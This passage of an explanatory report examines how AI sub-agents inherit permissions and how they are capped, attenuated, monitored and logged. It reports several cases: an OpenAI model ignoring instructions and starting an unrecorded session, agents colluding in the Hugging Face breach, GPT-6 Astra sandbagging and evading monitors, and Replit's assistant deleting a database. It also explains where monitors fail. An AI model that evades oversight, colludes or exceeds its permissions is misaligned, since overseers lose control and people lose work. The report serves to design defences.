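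Claude Code also lets a permissive parent override a stricter sub-agent, and as of November 2026 this applies to auto mode too. A sub-agent can also be looser than its parent. If the main session is in Manual mode, a sub-agent's definition file can put the sub-agent in auto mode but, at least in recent versions, not in the mode that skips prompts. Definition files often sit in a shared repository, so a colleague may have chosen the looser mode. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores the mode setting in sub-agents that come with a plugin.

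OpenClaw can allow different senders of chat messages to use different tools. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, a sub-agent keeps the sender policy that was in force when it started, even if the owner changes that policy later. Sub-agents already running for a sender therefore don't gain any new rights the sender is given, but they also keep the right to delete files if the owner takes it away from the sender. The owner can still restrict them by changing the sandbox settings or general tool restrictions, because OpenClaw applies the current versions of these throughout the run.

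Limits on tools can also be weaker than they look. OpenClaw gives every agent a shared set of logins in addition to its own, and no setting prevents this. In Claude Code, a sub-agent without the editing tools can still change files through the shell. For the branch clean-up, a rule that blocks `git push` for the whole session would be a stronger limit, because that command deletes branches from a shared server and the rule also applies to sub-agents. A login without write access is safer still, because it prevents the deletion however a script words the command.

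### Caps on depth, number and time

Companies have changed their caps on launches several times. Anthropic first capped nesting in Claude Code at five levels in June 2026 "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that, about six weeks later, nesting was off by default and a session could run only 20 sub-agents at once, so one message could no longer start an unlimited number of background agents. By late November the default was three levels. Anthropic had used three defaults in six months, which suggests it was still looking for the right number.

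| Product and date | Levels of sub-agents by default | Sub-agents at once by default | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, May 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | 30 minutes per sub-agent in jobs that read a table | OpenAI |
| Codex, September 2026 | No depth setting listed | Codex chooses, unless the user sets a number | None listed | OpenAI |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session, with exceptions | Optional limit on turns | Anthropic |
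| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 active for each agent | Optional, 15 minutes in OpenClaw's example | OpenClaw |

The main reasons OpenAI gave for its May defaults were that deeper nesting uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer.

A cap on how many sub-agents each agent can launch does little to limit the total if those sub-agents can launch their own. In OpenClaw, every nested agent can run five sub-agents of its own, so five levels could in theory produce 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at once.

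None of these caps would have saved `payments-rewrite`. They limit spending and slow the work down, which may give someone time to notice a problem, but they don't limit what any one agent can do.

### Attenuation

In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) gives a precise version of attenuation, the rule that no sub-agent may have more authority than its parent. A mandate, modelled on the civil-law contract by which one person acts for another, is a signed file that sets out what an agent may do and for whom. It lists the permitted tools and any restrictions on each tool's inputs. It also puts each tool in one of three oversight classes: run automatically, ask a person to confirm, or forbid.

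Suppose an agent with mandate M issues a narrower mandate M′ to a sub-agent. M′ is valid only if it passes four tests.

- **Actions:** Σ′ ⊆ Σ. Everything the sub-agent may do, its parent may do too.
- **Conditions:** Γ′ ⊇ Γ. The sub-agent is under all of its parent's conditions, such as working only at certain hours, and possibly others.
- **Time:** V′ ⊆ V. The sub-agent's mandate is valid only while its parent's is.
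- **Oversight:** κ′ ≥ κ for each action, where automatic < confirm < forbid. If the parent has to ask a person, so does the sub-agent.

The symbol for conditions points the other way because each added condition leaves fewer situations in which the agent may act. Σ has to mean the set of permitted calls, since a permission for just one repository is not literally an item on a list that covers all twelve repositories.

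The rule holds at any depth because subsets are transitive. If Σ₃ ⊆ Σ₂ and Σ₂ ⊆ Σ₁, then Σ₃ ⊆ Σ₁, so the developer's mandate limits even an agent the developer doesn't know about.

### One permitted launch and one refused

Suppose the developer signs a mandate for the orchestrator in the branch clean-up, and the orchestrator writes one for each sub-agent.

| | Orchestrator | Billing sub-agent | Website sub-agent |
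|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All twelve | Billing | Website |
| List branches | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Delete branches on the shared server | Ask a person | Ask a person | Automatic |
| Mandate ends | 18:00 | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| Outcome | Signed by the developer | Permitted | Refused |

The billing mandate passes all four tests. The website mandate passes the first three but fails on oversight, because it changes "ask a person" to "automatic". An orchestrator trying to finish quickly might well write such a mandate, and the developer would never see the prompts it had removed. Claude Code allows something close to this when a Manual session starts a sub-agent in auto mode.

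Mandato enforces the rule with a proxy, a program between the agents and the servers that run their tools. The servers accept connections only from the proxy. The proxy uses a fixed procedure, with no language model, to permit each call, refuse it or send it to a person. That person sees the proposed call next to the clause that requires confirmation. The website sub-agent could still start, but its mandate would be invalid, so the proxy would refuse all its calls, even harmless ones that list branches.

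Racioppi has not yet measured any of this. The system is still being built, and Racioppi leaves a machine-checked proof of the attenuation rule for future work. One open design question is how limits on quantity should work when an agent delegates. If the developer allows 60 deletions and the orchestrator writes "up to 60" into twelve mandates, the total allowed could be 60 or 720.

### Lending authority and budget in L3M

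L3M settles that question by having parents lend their budget, which L3M counts in calls to the model. If the orchestrator has 600 calls and lends 40 to each of the twelve sub-agents, it has 120 left. The harness would refuse a thirteenth sub-agent that asked for 150. The rule is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + a ≤ L,

where each *c* is a loan, *a* is what the parent has left and *L* is the parent's limit. Here 480 + 120 = 600. A sub-agent that launches its own checkers has to lend them part of its 40 calls, so extra levels don't add to the total as they do in OpenClaw.

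L3M treats other permissions in much the same way. A person writes the first grant, which might cover certain folders, branches and websites. When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of access in its grant, and every operation on files, Git or the network needs the matching token. An agent without a network token isn't shown any network tools.

When an agent asks to launch another, the harness checks the request against the parent's grant. If the orchestrator asked for access to a thirteenth repository, the harness would refuse the launch instead of trimming the request. The refusal alerts the orchestrator to the problem at once, whereas a sub-agent launched with less access than requested might run into it halfway through the job. The grant also covers the right to launch, and one setting allows only sub-agents that end when the call that started them returns.

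Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They prove that a sub-agent's grant at launch never exceeds its parent's. Their proof for the whole tree is slightly weaker because each agent has its own branches and mailbox, and its sub-agents may receive access to them. A sub-agent several levels down can therefore hold slightly more than the first agent's written grant. The proof also no longer applies once a person changes a grant by hand, and the budget proof covers only a single batch of loans. The proofs cover individual checks, and the claim that these checks together make the system secure rests on ordinary argument and tests.

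### What strict limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues also tested how much work an agent can do under strict limits. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In one version, the agent had only "tame" tools, meaning tools whose effects L3M can undo or whose reach a token restricts in advance. It solved 27.0% of the tasks at least once. With a shell, L3M solved 41.7%, and Claude Code with all permission checks off solved 59.5%.

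Eisenach and colleagues find it promising that tame tools can do about two-thirds of what the shell can. For a company, that could also mean losing about a third of the work. The gap between the two L3M versions is only about five tasks, so neither fraction is precise. The comparison with Claude Code is weaker evidence about the effect of limits, because Claude Code also had network access and nobody had yet tuned L3M for performance.

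In another version, the agent kept its shell and a second model reviewed every shell command. These commands made up a quarter of all tool calls, and 2.4% of them ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. That is 0.6% of all calls, or about two questions in a run of 360 calls. The branch clean-up would probably raise more questions, since the test tasks ran in isolated containers where there was less to damage.

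Launching a sub-agent can also improve safety if its limits are strict. If an agent has to act on a bug report that anyone could have written, L3M can give the report to a new sub-agent with no access to files or the network. A small program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" from that sub-agent. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can change which word comes back, which gives them at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence, but can't send the main agent an instruction.

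### Checking again during the run, and stopping everyone

The developer may change their mind after the launch, so Mandato checks every tool call against the whole chain of mandates, from the developer's down. If the developer revokes the first mandate two minutes into the run, the next deletion should fail in all twelve repositories. The proxy needs an up-to-date list of revocations, and it refuses every call if its list is older than a set age. With a maximum age of ten seconds, deletions could continue for about ten seconds after the revocation. However, a network fault between the proxy and the list would stop all the work.

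OpenClaw makes a similar check of every parent, up to the main agent, before a sub-agent uses stored memory. If someone has reset one of those parents since the launch, the sub-agent loses access to the memory until the user launches it again.

A stop order has to reach sub-agents too, or they may keep running after their parent has stopped. In OpenClaw, cancelling an orchestrator also cancels everything below it. If a user resets a conversation and OpenClaw can't cancel all its sub-agents, it reports the failure and keeps the conversation, so the user can see what is still running and try again. L3M shuts down the deepest agents first and deletes each one's grant, so nothing can run under its name again. In Claude Code, if the user stops a sub-agent, Claude can't restart it just by sending it a message.

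All of this works only for launches that the harness has recorded. OpenAI's model started a second session by typing a command, and a stop order that follows the recorded tree could miss such a session. An L3M agent with only tame tools has no shell to type that command in. Mandato's proxy would still block the unrecorded session's tool calls, provided they had to go through it. Racioppi's design also assumes a single authority. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that an organisation can impose controls on a whole system only if it governs every agent in it.

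### When an agent stays within its limits

Suppose the developer does want old branches deleted and signs a mandate that lets agents delete them in all twelve repositories without asking. The billing sub-agent deletes `payments-rewrite`, and four months of work are lost. Every check passes because the sub-agent worked in the right repository, at a permitted hour and within its budget. Racioppi concedes that such constraints "bound authority, not judgment".

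L3M might not request a review either. It classes a push to a server named in the grant as tame, even though nobody can undo it, because a person approved the server beforehand. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that "a tame action taken for a bad reason is still tame". If the grant covered deleting other people's branches, all 60 deletions could run without review. The developer could turn on review for every call, but would then rely on a reviewer's judgement again.

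Tighter rules would help, though they can be hard to write. Under the decision rule as Racioppi states it, the proxy permits a call if any automatic permission covers it, so a separate clause forbidding the deletion of `hotfix/` branches would not override a broad permission to delete. Protecting unmerged work is harder still, because a mandate can restrict a tool's inputs and the circumstances of a call, such as the time of day, but it can't test whether a branch has been merged, which is a fact about the repository. The developer could instead give the sub-agents a tool that deletes only fully merged branches, and no other way to write to the server.

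A mandate can also list the exact branches that agents may delete. The developer could choose these branches after a read-only first run. The developer would still decide whether `payments-rewrite` may be deleted, but would do so before any agent was able to delete it.

The special tool would protect `payments-rewrite` without anyone reading a list, but only because somebody had anticipated unmerged work. It would still delete a fully merged branch that a colleague needed for a test on Monday.

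## The case for watching whole runs and stepping in

Advance limits and step-by-step approvals can both fail when harm comes from a combination of steps, because a limit protects only what somebody thought of and an approval covers only the step under review. Suppose a sub-agent in the branch clean-up deletes `payments-rewrite`. Git servers usually keep the commits of a deleted branch for a while, so the author could still recover her work, and a reviewer might therefore allow the deletion. An hour later, another sub-agent tidying the server's settings shortens that retention period from ninety days to one, which also looks like housekeeping. Two days later, four months of work are permanently lost, although either step alone would have been tolerable.

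People who favour watching whole runs conclude that somebody has to see both steps and be able to stop the second. OpenAI argues that when a model works alone for hours, days or weeks, overseers have to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. Watching is also practical, because the developer answers no prompts while the run goes well and nobody has to predict every way it might go badly.

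### Anthropic's argument against approving every action

Anthropic used records of how people work with Claude Code to argue for this kind of oversight. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

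Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says rules should instead focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight already allows this approach for most high-risk systems.

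The figures fit Anthropic's explanation but also fit others. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the beginners who approved each step had never changed the setting. Anthropic mentions both possibilities. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

People's reasons for interrupting matter more for safety. Claude inferred these reasons from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists. The data are evidence that people steer agents while they work, but not that people stop the actions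 an approval prompt is supposed to catch.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But a regulator could still find the figures worrying, because human involvement is lowest where the work is hardest to follow.

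On complex tasks, Claude pauses to ask a question more often than users interrupt it, and Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight. In the branch clean-up, it would help if the orchestrator asked what "old" meant, since its sub-agents normally can't ask.

### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

A person can't read every step of a run that lasts for days, so OpenAI built a model-based monitor to do most of the reading. OpenAI built it because of the long-running model that later started the nested Codex session. That model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture, but it was also unusually persistent. It often kept trying when something blocked it, while earlier models tended to give up and return to the user.

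In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Incidents like this led OpenAI to pause internal access while it built new tests, retrained the model and added the monitor.

The monitor checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect a long session, including the model's past actions and the monitor's interventions.

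The decision therefore goes back to the person who knows what the task was for. This is an advantage over a reviewer that has to infer the user's wishes from a few messages. But that person also wants the job finished, and after several false alarms may press "continue" without reading much.

In the replay test, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, but OpenAI gave no rates for catches, misses or false alarms. The task set was small, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying failures like these, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

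OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. Besides the nested session, though, the monitor missed a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the rating may be fair as a description of what happened, but the monitor should get little credit for that outcome.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the report is less likely to include attempts that the monitor missed. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less, but has not published how much less cautious it is now.

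### How OpenAI watches its own coding agents

OpenAI runs similar monitors over its employees' use of coding agents. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they covered "a significant majority" of that use and many of the training runs for its most advanced models. They covered less of its other research work. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

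These monitors examine an agent's tool calls, the order of those calls and, where available, its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. OpenAI lists deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and destructive behaviour among the things they look for. When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run. If the staff paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

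If both steps took their full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor detected a problem. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers, and ultimately wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a person having to act.

The alerts here go to specialists, whereas the monitor for long runs alerts the user. In the branch clean-up, a security engineer would recognise sixty deletions in two minutes as suspicious but would not know whose branch `payments-rewrite` was. The developer would know whose it was but might think sixty deletions normal for a clean-up.

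### Following many agents on one screen

A person who wants to step in without waiting for an alarm needs to see what all the agents are doing. Claude Code shows sub-agents as a tree, and each row has a count of the agents below it and a path back to the main session. If each sub-agent in the branch clean-up launched a checker for every planned deletion, the billing row would show a count of five. If it showed 40, the developer would know that something had gone wrong there without reading any transcript.

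The tree shows where the agents are, but the developer has to open a session to learn what an agent has done. Switching between threads in Codex is fine for finding out why one sub-agent is stuck. But the developer would have to read two threads, and remember the first while reading the second, to spot the danger in the deleted branch and the shortened recovery period.

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display organised around goals instead of agents. The user describes a task, and the orchestrator turns it into a hierarchy of goals that the user can correct before work begins. In Zhou's example, a trip to San Francisco becomes goals for a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The steps toward each goal stay hidden unless the user wants to inspect them. If the flight clashes with an evening show, the display highlights both goals and suggests repairs. Only the affected parts of the work pause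 while the user decides.

To detect such problems, a program scores each goal:

S = (hard constraints met ÷ all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met ÷ all soft constraints)

A hard constraint is a requirement, such as a maximum fare, while a soft one is a preference. The number λ sets how much preferences count. The score alone can mislead because, with λ = 0.5, a result that meets two of three requirements and every preference scores 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17, while one that meets every requirement but no preferences scores only 1. OrchVis therefore reports separately whether the goal has been achieved.

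This design would save the developer a lot of reading, but it depends on the goals being right. If the agreed goal were "no branches older than ninety days remain", deleting `payments-rewrite` would count as progress, and the display would hide the deletion because nothing had gone wrong by that measure. A requirement such as "no unmerged work is lost" would be better, and a program can check it, but the developer would again have to think of the exception beforehand.

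Zhou reports no user study of OrchVis and leaves one for future work. The paper cites earlier research in which people preferred working with one orchestrating agent to managing several agents themselves. But preferring an interface doesn't mean noticing errors with it, so nobody yet knows whether OrchVis makes people better overseers.

### What overseers knew before the Hugging Face breach

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity evaluation, but they advised that it did not need to stop. The leaders handling an outage in early July did not understand why it mattered that agents were exchanging messages, and OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over the following week. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity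 on 19 July and linked it to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. The monitors that read agents' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. OpenAI now requires them for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. No user had asked for a team, and no orchestrator had launched the agents to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators came from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

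OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then, knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. An alarm would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded better than it did in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report shows that it both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

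The incident also shows why watching each agent separately can be a mistake. A note to another agent or a request for help may look trivial in one agent's record. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents' records and found that nine of the agents had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. A reader of any one record might have seen only an agent doing a small task, and the organisation behind it became visible only when the investigators put the records together.

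However, a monitor reading one agent at a time could have learned that the group existed, because many of the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about having joined it. OpenAI's claim about its current monitors probably depends on that openness. But in the branch clean-up, the agent that shortens the recovery period might not know that another agent had deleted anything, so its reasoning could be complete and honest and still contain no hint of the danger.

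Monitoring the whole group requires a way to tell which runs belong together. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish because it controls the harness. When other companies build agents on its models, Anthropic receives separate requests and has "no reliable way" to link them into sessions. In those cases, the company running the agents may be the only one able to watch a whole run.

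### Alarms that come too late

A pause can't undo what an agent has already done. If each of the twelve sub-agents deletes a branch every 30 seconds, all 60 branches are gone in two and a half minutes. Notifying staff within 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's goal, would be too late to help the developer. Even a monitor that paused the run after the third deletion would help only if those three branches didn't matter or somebody could restore them.

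An agent's action can quickly become permanent. OpenAI soon closed the public submission that the model had posted to GitHub, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The submission revealed only a better way to train a small model, but if it had contained customer data or a password, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

Defenders of monitoring can answer that most actions are easier to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million calls, that is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. The share also varies greatly with the task, and in the branch clean-up it could be as high as 60 out of 360, or 17%. It seems sensible to rely on monitoring where damage builds up gradually, as it did over several days in July, and to require prior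 approval or a firm limit where a single step can do serious harm.

### Too much for people to read

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, had far better conditions than an ordinary user. They worked at OpenAI for six days, with access to its staff and about $400,000 worth of free model use. Even so, they could not read all of the about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of their automated classifiers had particular trouble distinguishing two of the ways agents were trying to cheat.

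A person watching live has less time and must decide before the run ends. In practice, then, monitoring whole runs also means trusting a second model, and the worry that two models might make the same mistake applies here too. Unlike a reviewer that sees one command at a time, the monitor can notice a pattern, and it usually has more evidence. But the person who has to judge the alarm then has more text to read. A developer can read one proposed deletion in seconds, while a warning about a six-hour run may take half an hour to check.

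### When the reasoning is harder to read

Many of these monitors depend on a chain of thought that reveals what the model is trying to do. OpenAI reports that the chain of thought reveals this less dependably in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI, which defines the change as a decrease in how much the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

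OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol had over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and while pushing it to evade its monitors. When pushed, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

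Those evasions happened mostly because OpenAI had instructed the model to attempt them. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour is the natural explanation, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could mean that the misbehaviour had become harder to see.

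The loss matters less when the harmful act is visible. A monitor can see a sub-agent's command to delete `payments-rewrite` without knowing the reason for it. The loss matters more when the harm is a failure to act, such as a checker ignoring a fault on purpose, because a dishonest checker and a careless one could make exactly the same tool calls.

OpenAI has kept monitoring despite the decline. It reviews full runs of Astra inside the company, including the chain of thought, and has added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing. It also says the results show that we need ways to check models without relying on their chain of thought.

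Some outside experts worry more about future models than about OpenAI's Astra. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes their concern about looped Transformers, a design that runs a model's internal computation through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything down. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, but they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping that reasoning readable.

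## Whether a record can show who ordered what

A harness can record which agent started which, and with what instructions, even if a model's reasoning becomes harder to read. All four approaches to oversight depend on such a record, whether to show what a person approved, compare an action with the user's words, trace permissions back to whoever granted them, or link the sessions of one run.

A monitor can work from an incomplete record because someone checks its alarms, but a company that has to decide who is responsible for four months of lost work needs something closer to proof. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of the coding service Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. It is easy to establish that the assistant deleted the database, but it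 may be impossible to determine on whose authority or under which policy it acted.

### What a launch entry has to hold

In the branch clean-up, the entry for the billing repository might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the billing repository | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:41 | Whether the launch came before or after a correction from the user |
| Parent and child | `main` started `billing-07` | Which session gave the order |
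| Instruction, in full | "Delete all stale remote branches in the billing repository. Stale means no commits for ninety days." | What the sub-agent knew, and that nobody told it about `hotfix/` |
| Author of the instruction | The model in `main` | That these are not the developer's words |
| Permissions | List and delete branches, billing repository only | The worst the sub-agent could do |
| Model | Exact name and version | Which model to use in a later test |
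| Approver | No person; the session's settings allowed it | Whether anybody agreed to this launch |
| Result | "Removed 5 stale branches" | What the orchestrator had to work from |
| End of session | 14:05:12, finished | Whether the sub-agent could still be running |

The record has to show the permissions in force, since a parent agent's settings can override those in a sub-agent's definition file. It also has to include the full instruction, because a summary would probably not mention that the `hotfix/` limit was missing.

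The result and end time aren't available at launch, so the harness has to add them in a second entry with the same child identifier. If the second entry is missing, the sub-agent may still be running, or it may have finished without the harness recording it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a similar ambiguity between a step that never happened and one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run, but regard the problem as unsolved.

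They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never includes, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Without an approver field, for example, a company can't use the log to check whether a person approved every launch.

### From a deleted branch back to the request

Here is a shortened log for the same repository.

| Entry | Time | Session | Parent | Event |
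|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | `main` | none | The user types "Clean up the old branches in all twelve repositories" |
| 2 | 14:02:41 | `main` | none | The harness starts `billing-07` with the instruction above |
| 3 | 14:02:55 | `billing-07` | `main` | The sub-agent lists the branches and their dates |
| 4 | 14:03:40 | `billing-07` | `main` | The sub-agent deletes `payments-rewrite` from the shared server |
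| 5 | 14:05:12 | `billing-07` | `main` | The sub-agent finishes and reports "Removed 5 stale branches" |

Suppose the author of `payments-rewrite` comes back from leave and asks who deleted her work. Entry 4 leads her to `billing-07`, whose parent is `main`. Entry 2 contains the model-written order that `main` sent, and entry 1 contains the developer's own words. The ninety-day rule therefore came from the orchestrator, though the developer is still responsible for the vague request and for the settings that allowed the launch.

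Suppose the log had no parent column and entry 2 did not name the child. Suppose too that a colleague's scheduled session was tidying branches that afternoon through the same login, with its own sub-agents. The log would still show that `billing-07` deleted the branch at 14:03:40, but not which session started `billing-07`. Nobody could then establish whether the developer or the colleague should answer for the deletion, whether the ninety-day rule was the reason for it, or which other deletions came from the same order. `billing-07` began work 14 seconds after entry 2, which suggests that the developer's session started it, but the colleague's session could have launched a sub-agent in the same few seconds.

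Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general version of this. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. If nothing in a log depends on which delegation an action belonged to, at least two ways of assigning actions to delegations fit the same log. Their printed example fails because the two assignments it compares are identical, but the result still holds, since moving any single action to the other delegation would leave the log unchanged. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so the paper is useful mainly for its finding that ordinary audit logs have no lasting identifier for a delegation and no way to represent one agent launching another.

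Even a parent identifier doesn't always show which request led to an action. If the developer asks `main` for a clean-up and then for help with a release, the sub-agents for both requests have the same parent. Mishra and Sharad would therefore also tag every action, as it happens, with an identifier for its delegation. That would link the deletion to the right request, but it would not show whether the request itself, a model's misreading or planted text caused the deletion.

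A good guess may be enough for some purposes, such as assigning costs. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) proposes a system that charges each call to a model to a business transaction, such as a customer's order. When the links between records break, the system matches the records by shared data, such as an order number, or by probability, and notes how confident it is. In a simulation on invented data, it still assigned more than 99% of costs when no links survived. But an order number identifies one order, whereas "billing repository" would fit both the developer's request and the colleague's. Charging a few cents to the wrong order also matters less than blaming the wrong person.

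### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Programmers already have a standard way to link records across programs, called a trace, which is a tree of entries called spans. According to *A^2E* (2026), each span records the start, end and status of one operation, and links between parent and child spans show how one operation led to another. The trace of the branch clean-up would have the developer's request at the top, twelve launches below it and 30 tool calls below each launch. A reader could follow the links from a deletion up to the request.

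A trace can link a request across agents only if each program passes on the trace's identifiers. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents, including an orchestrator, in which each agent writes its own log. The agents don't include the trace's identifiers in their messages, so someone has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to another.

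OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for such records. As of April 2026, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined one span for creating an agent and another for invoking one. A trace that follows these conventions would normally include four of the nine fields in the launch entry: the time, the parent and child, the model, and the end. The instruction and the result are optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that such text is likely to contain sensitive information. The conventions list no field for the instruction's author, the permissions, or the approver.

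Companies can add these fields themselves, but other companies' software may not be able to read them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes shared definitions for the missing information, which existing traces could include. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also lists messages between agents among the things ordinary tracing doesn't fully capture.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them in June 2026 to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. In November, Acharya still gave their overall status as "Development". A company that adopts them now may have to convert its old records later.

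Solozobov tested how fully software could reconstruct an agent's decision from six trace formats, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The most complete format met 85.7% of the requirements and the least complete met 42.9%, which would be six and three of the seven properties tested. All six lacked the reasoning behind the decision. The study used one worked example per format and one person's judgement, so it is weak evidence about records from daily use.

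*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments. The paper infers that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the result, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine out of ten environments would also fall outside the 28%.

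### The harness's log and the agent's own account

An agent might report that it "removed 60 stale branches across 12 repositories." That may be true, but it doesn't identify who decided what "stale" meant. *SARC* (2026) argues that an orchestrator's record must therefore give the full details of each sub-agent's action, including who requested, planned and carried it out, and on whose authority. A summary such as "the agent decided X" makes a decision by whoever instructed the agent look like the agent's own.

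A harness can record these details without relying on a model to report them. In L3M, Amazon's experimental harness, only the harness writes each agent's log and the ledger of parents and grants. Eisenach and colleagues designed it to record an action before carrying it out. If the computer crashes in between, the log may contain a deletion that never happened, but it shouldn't omit one that did. An investigator would then have to check the server to see whether the branch was gone.

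OpenHands has used a simpler form of the same idea. Rombaut describes its architecture as event-sourced, meaning the software stores actions and results as a sequence of events and works out the current state from them. A delegation can then be another event in that sequence, so a reader finds it among the commands and file edits instead of in a separate log. OpenHands has since replaced its delegation mechanism, so the current product may work differently.

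The agent's account can still help explain why something happened. The harness's log would contain the ninety-day rule, but the orchestrator's reason for choosing ninety days might appear only in its reasoning. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct such reasoning from a run's stored state. If the developer asks the orchestrator a week later, it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the original choice.

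### Hash-chained logs

An agent with a shell could edit a log stored in a folder it can write to, and so could an employee who wanted to hide a mistake. A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns text into a short code that changes if the text does. The harness computes a code for each entry *e* from that entry and the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

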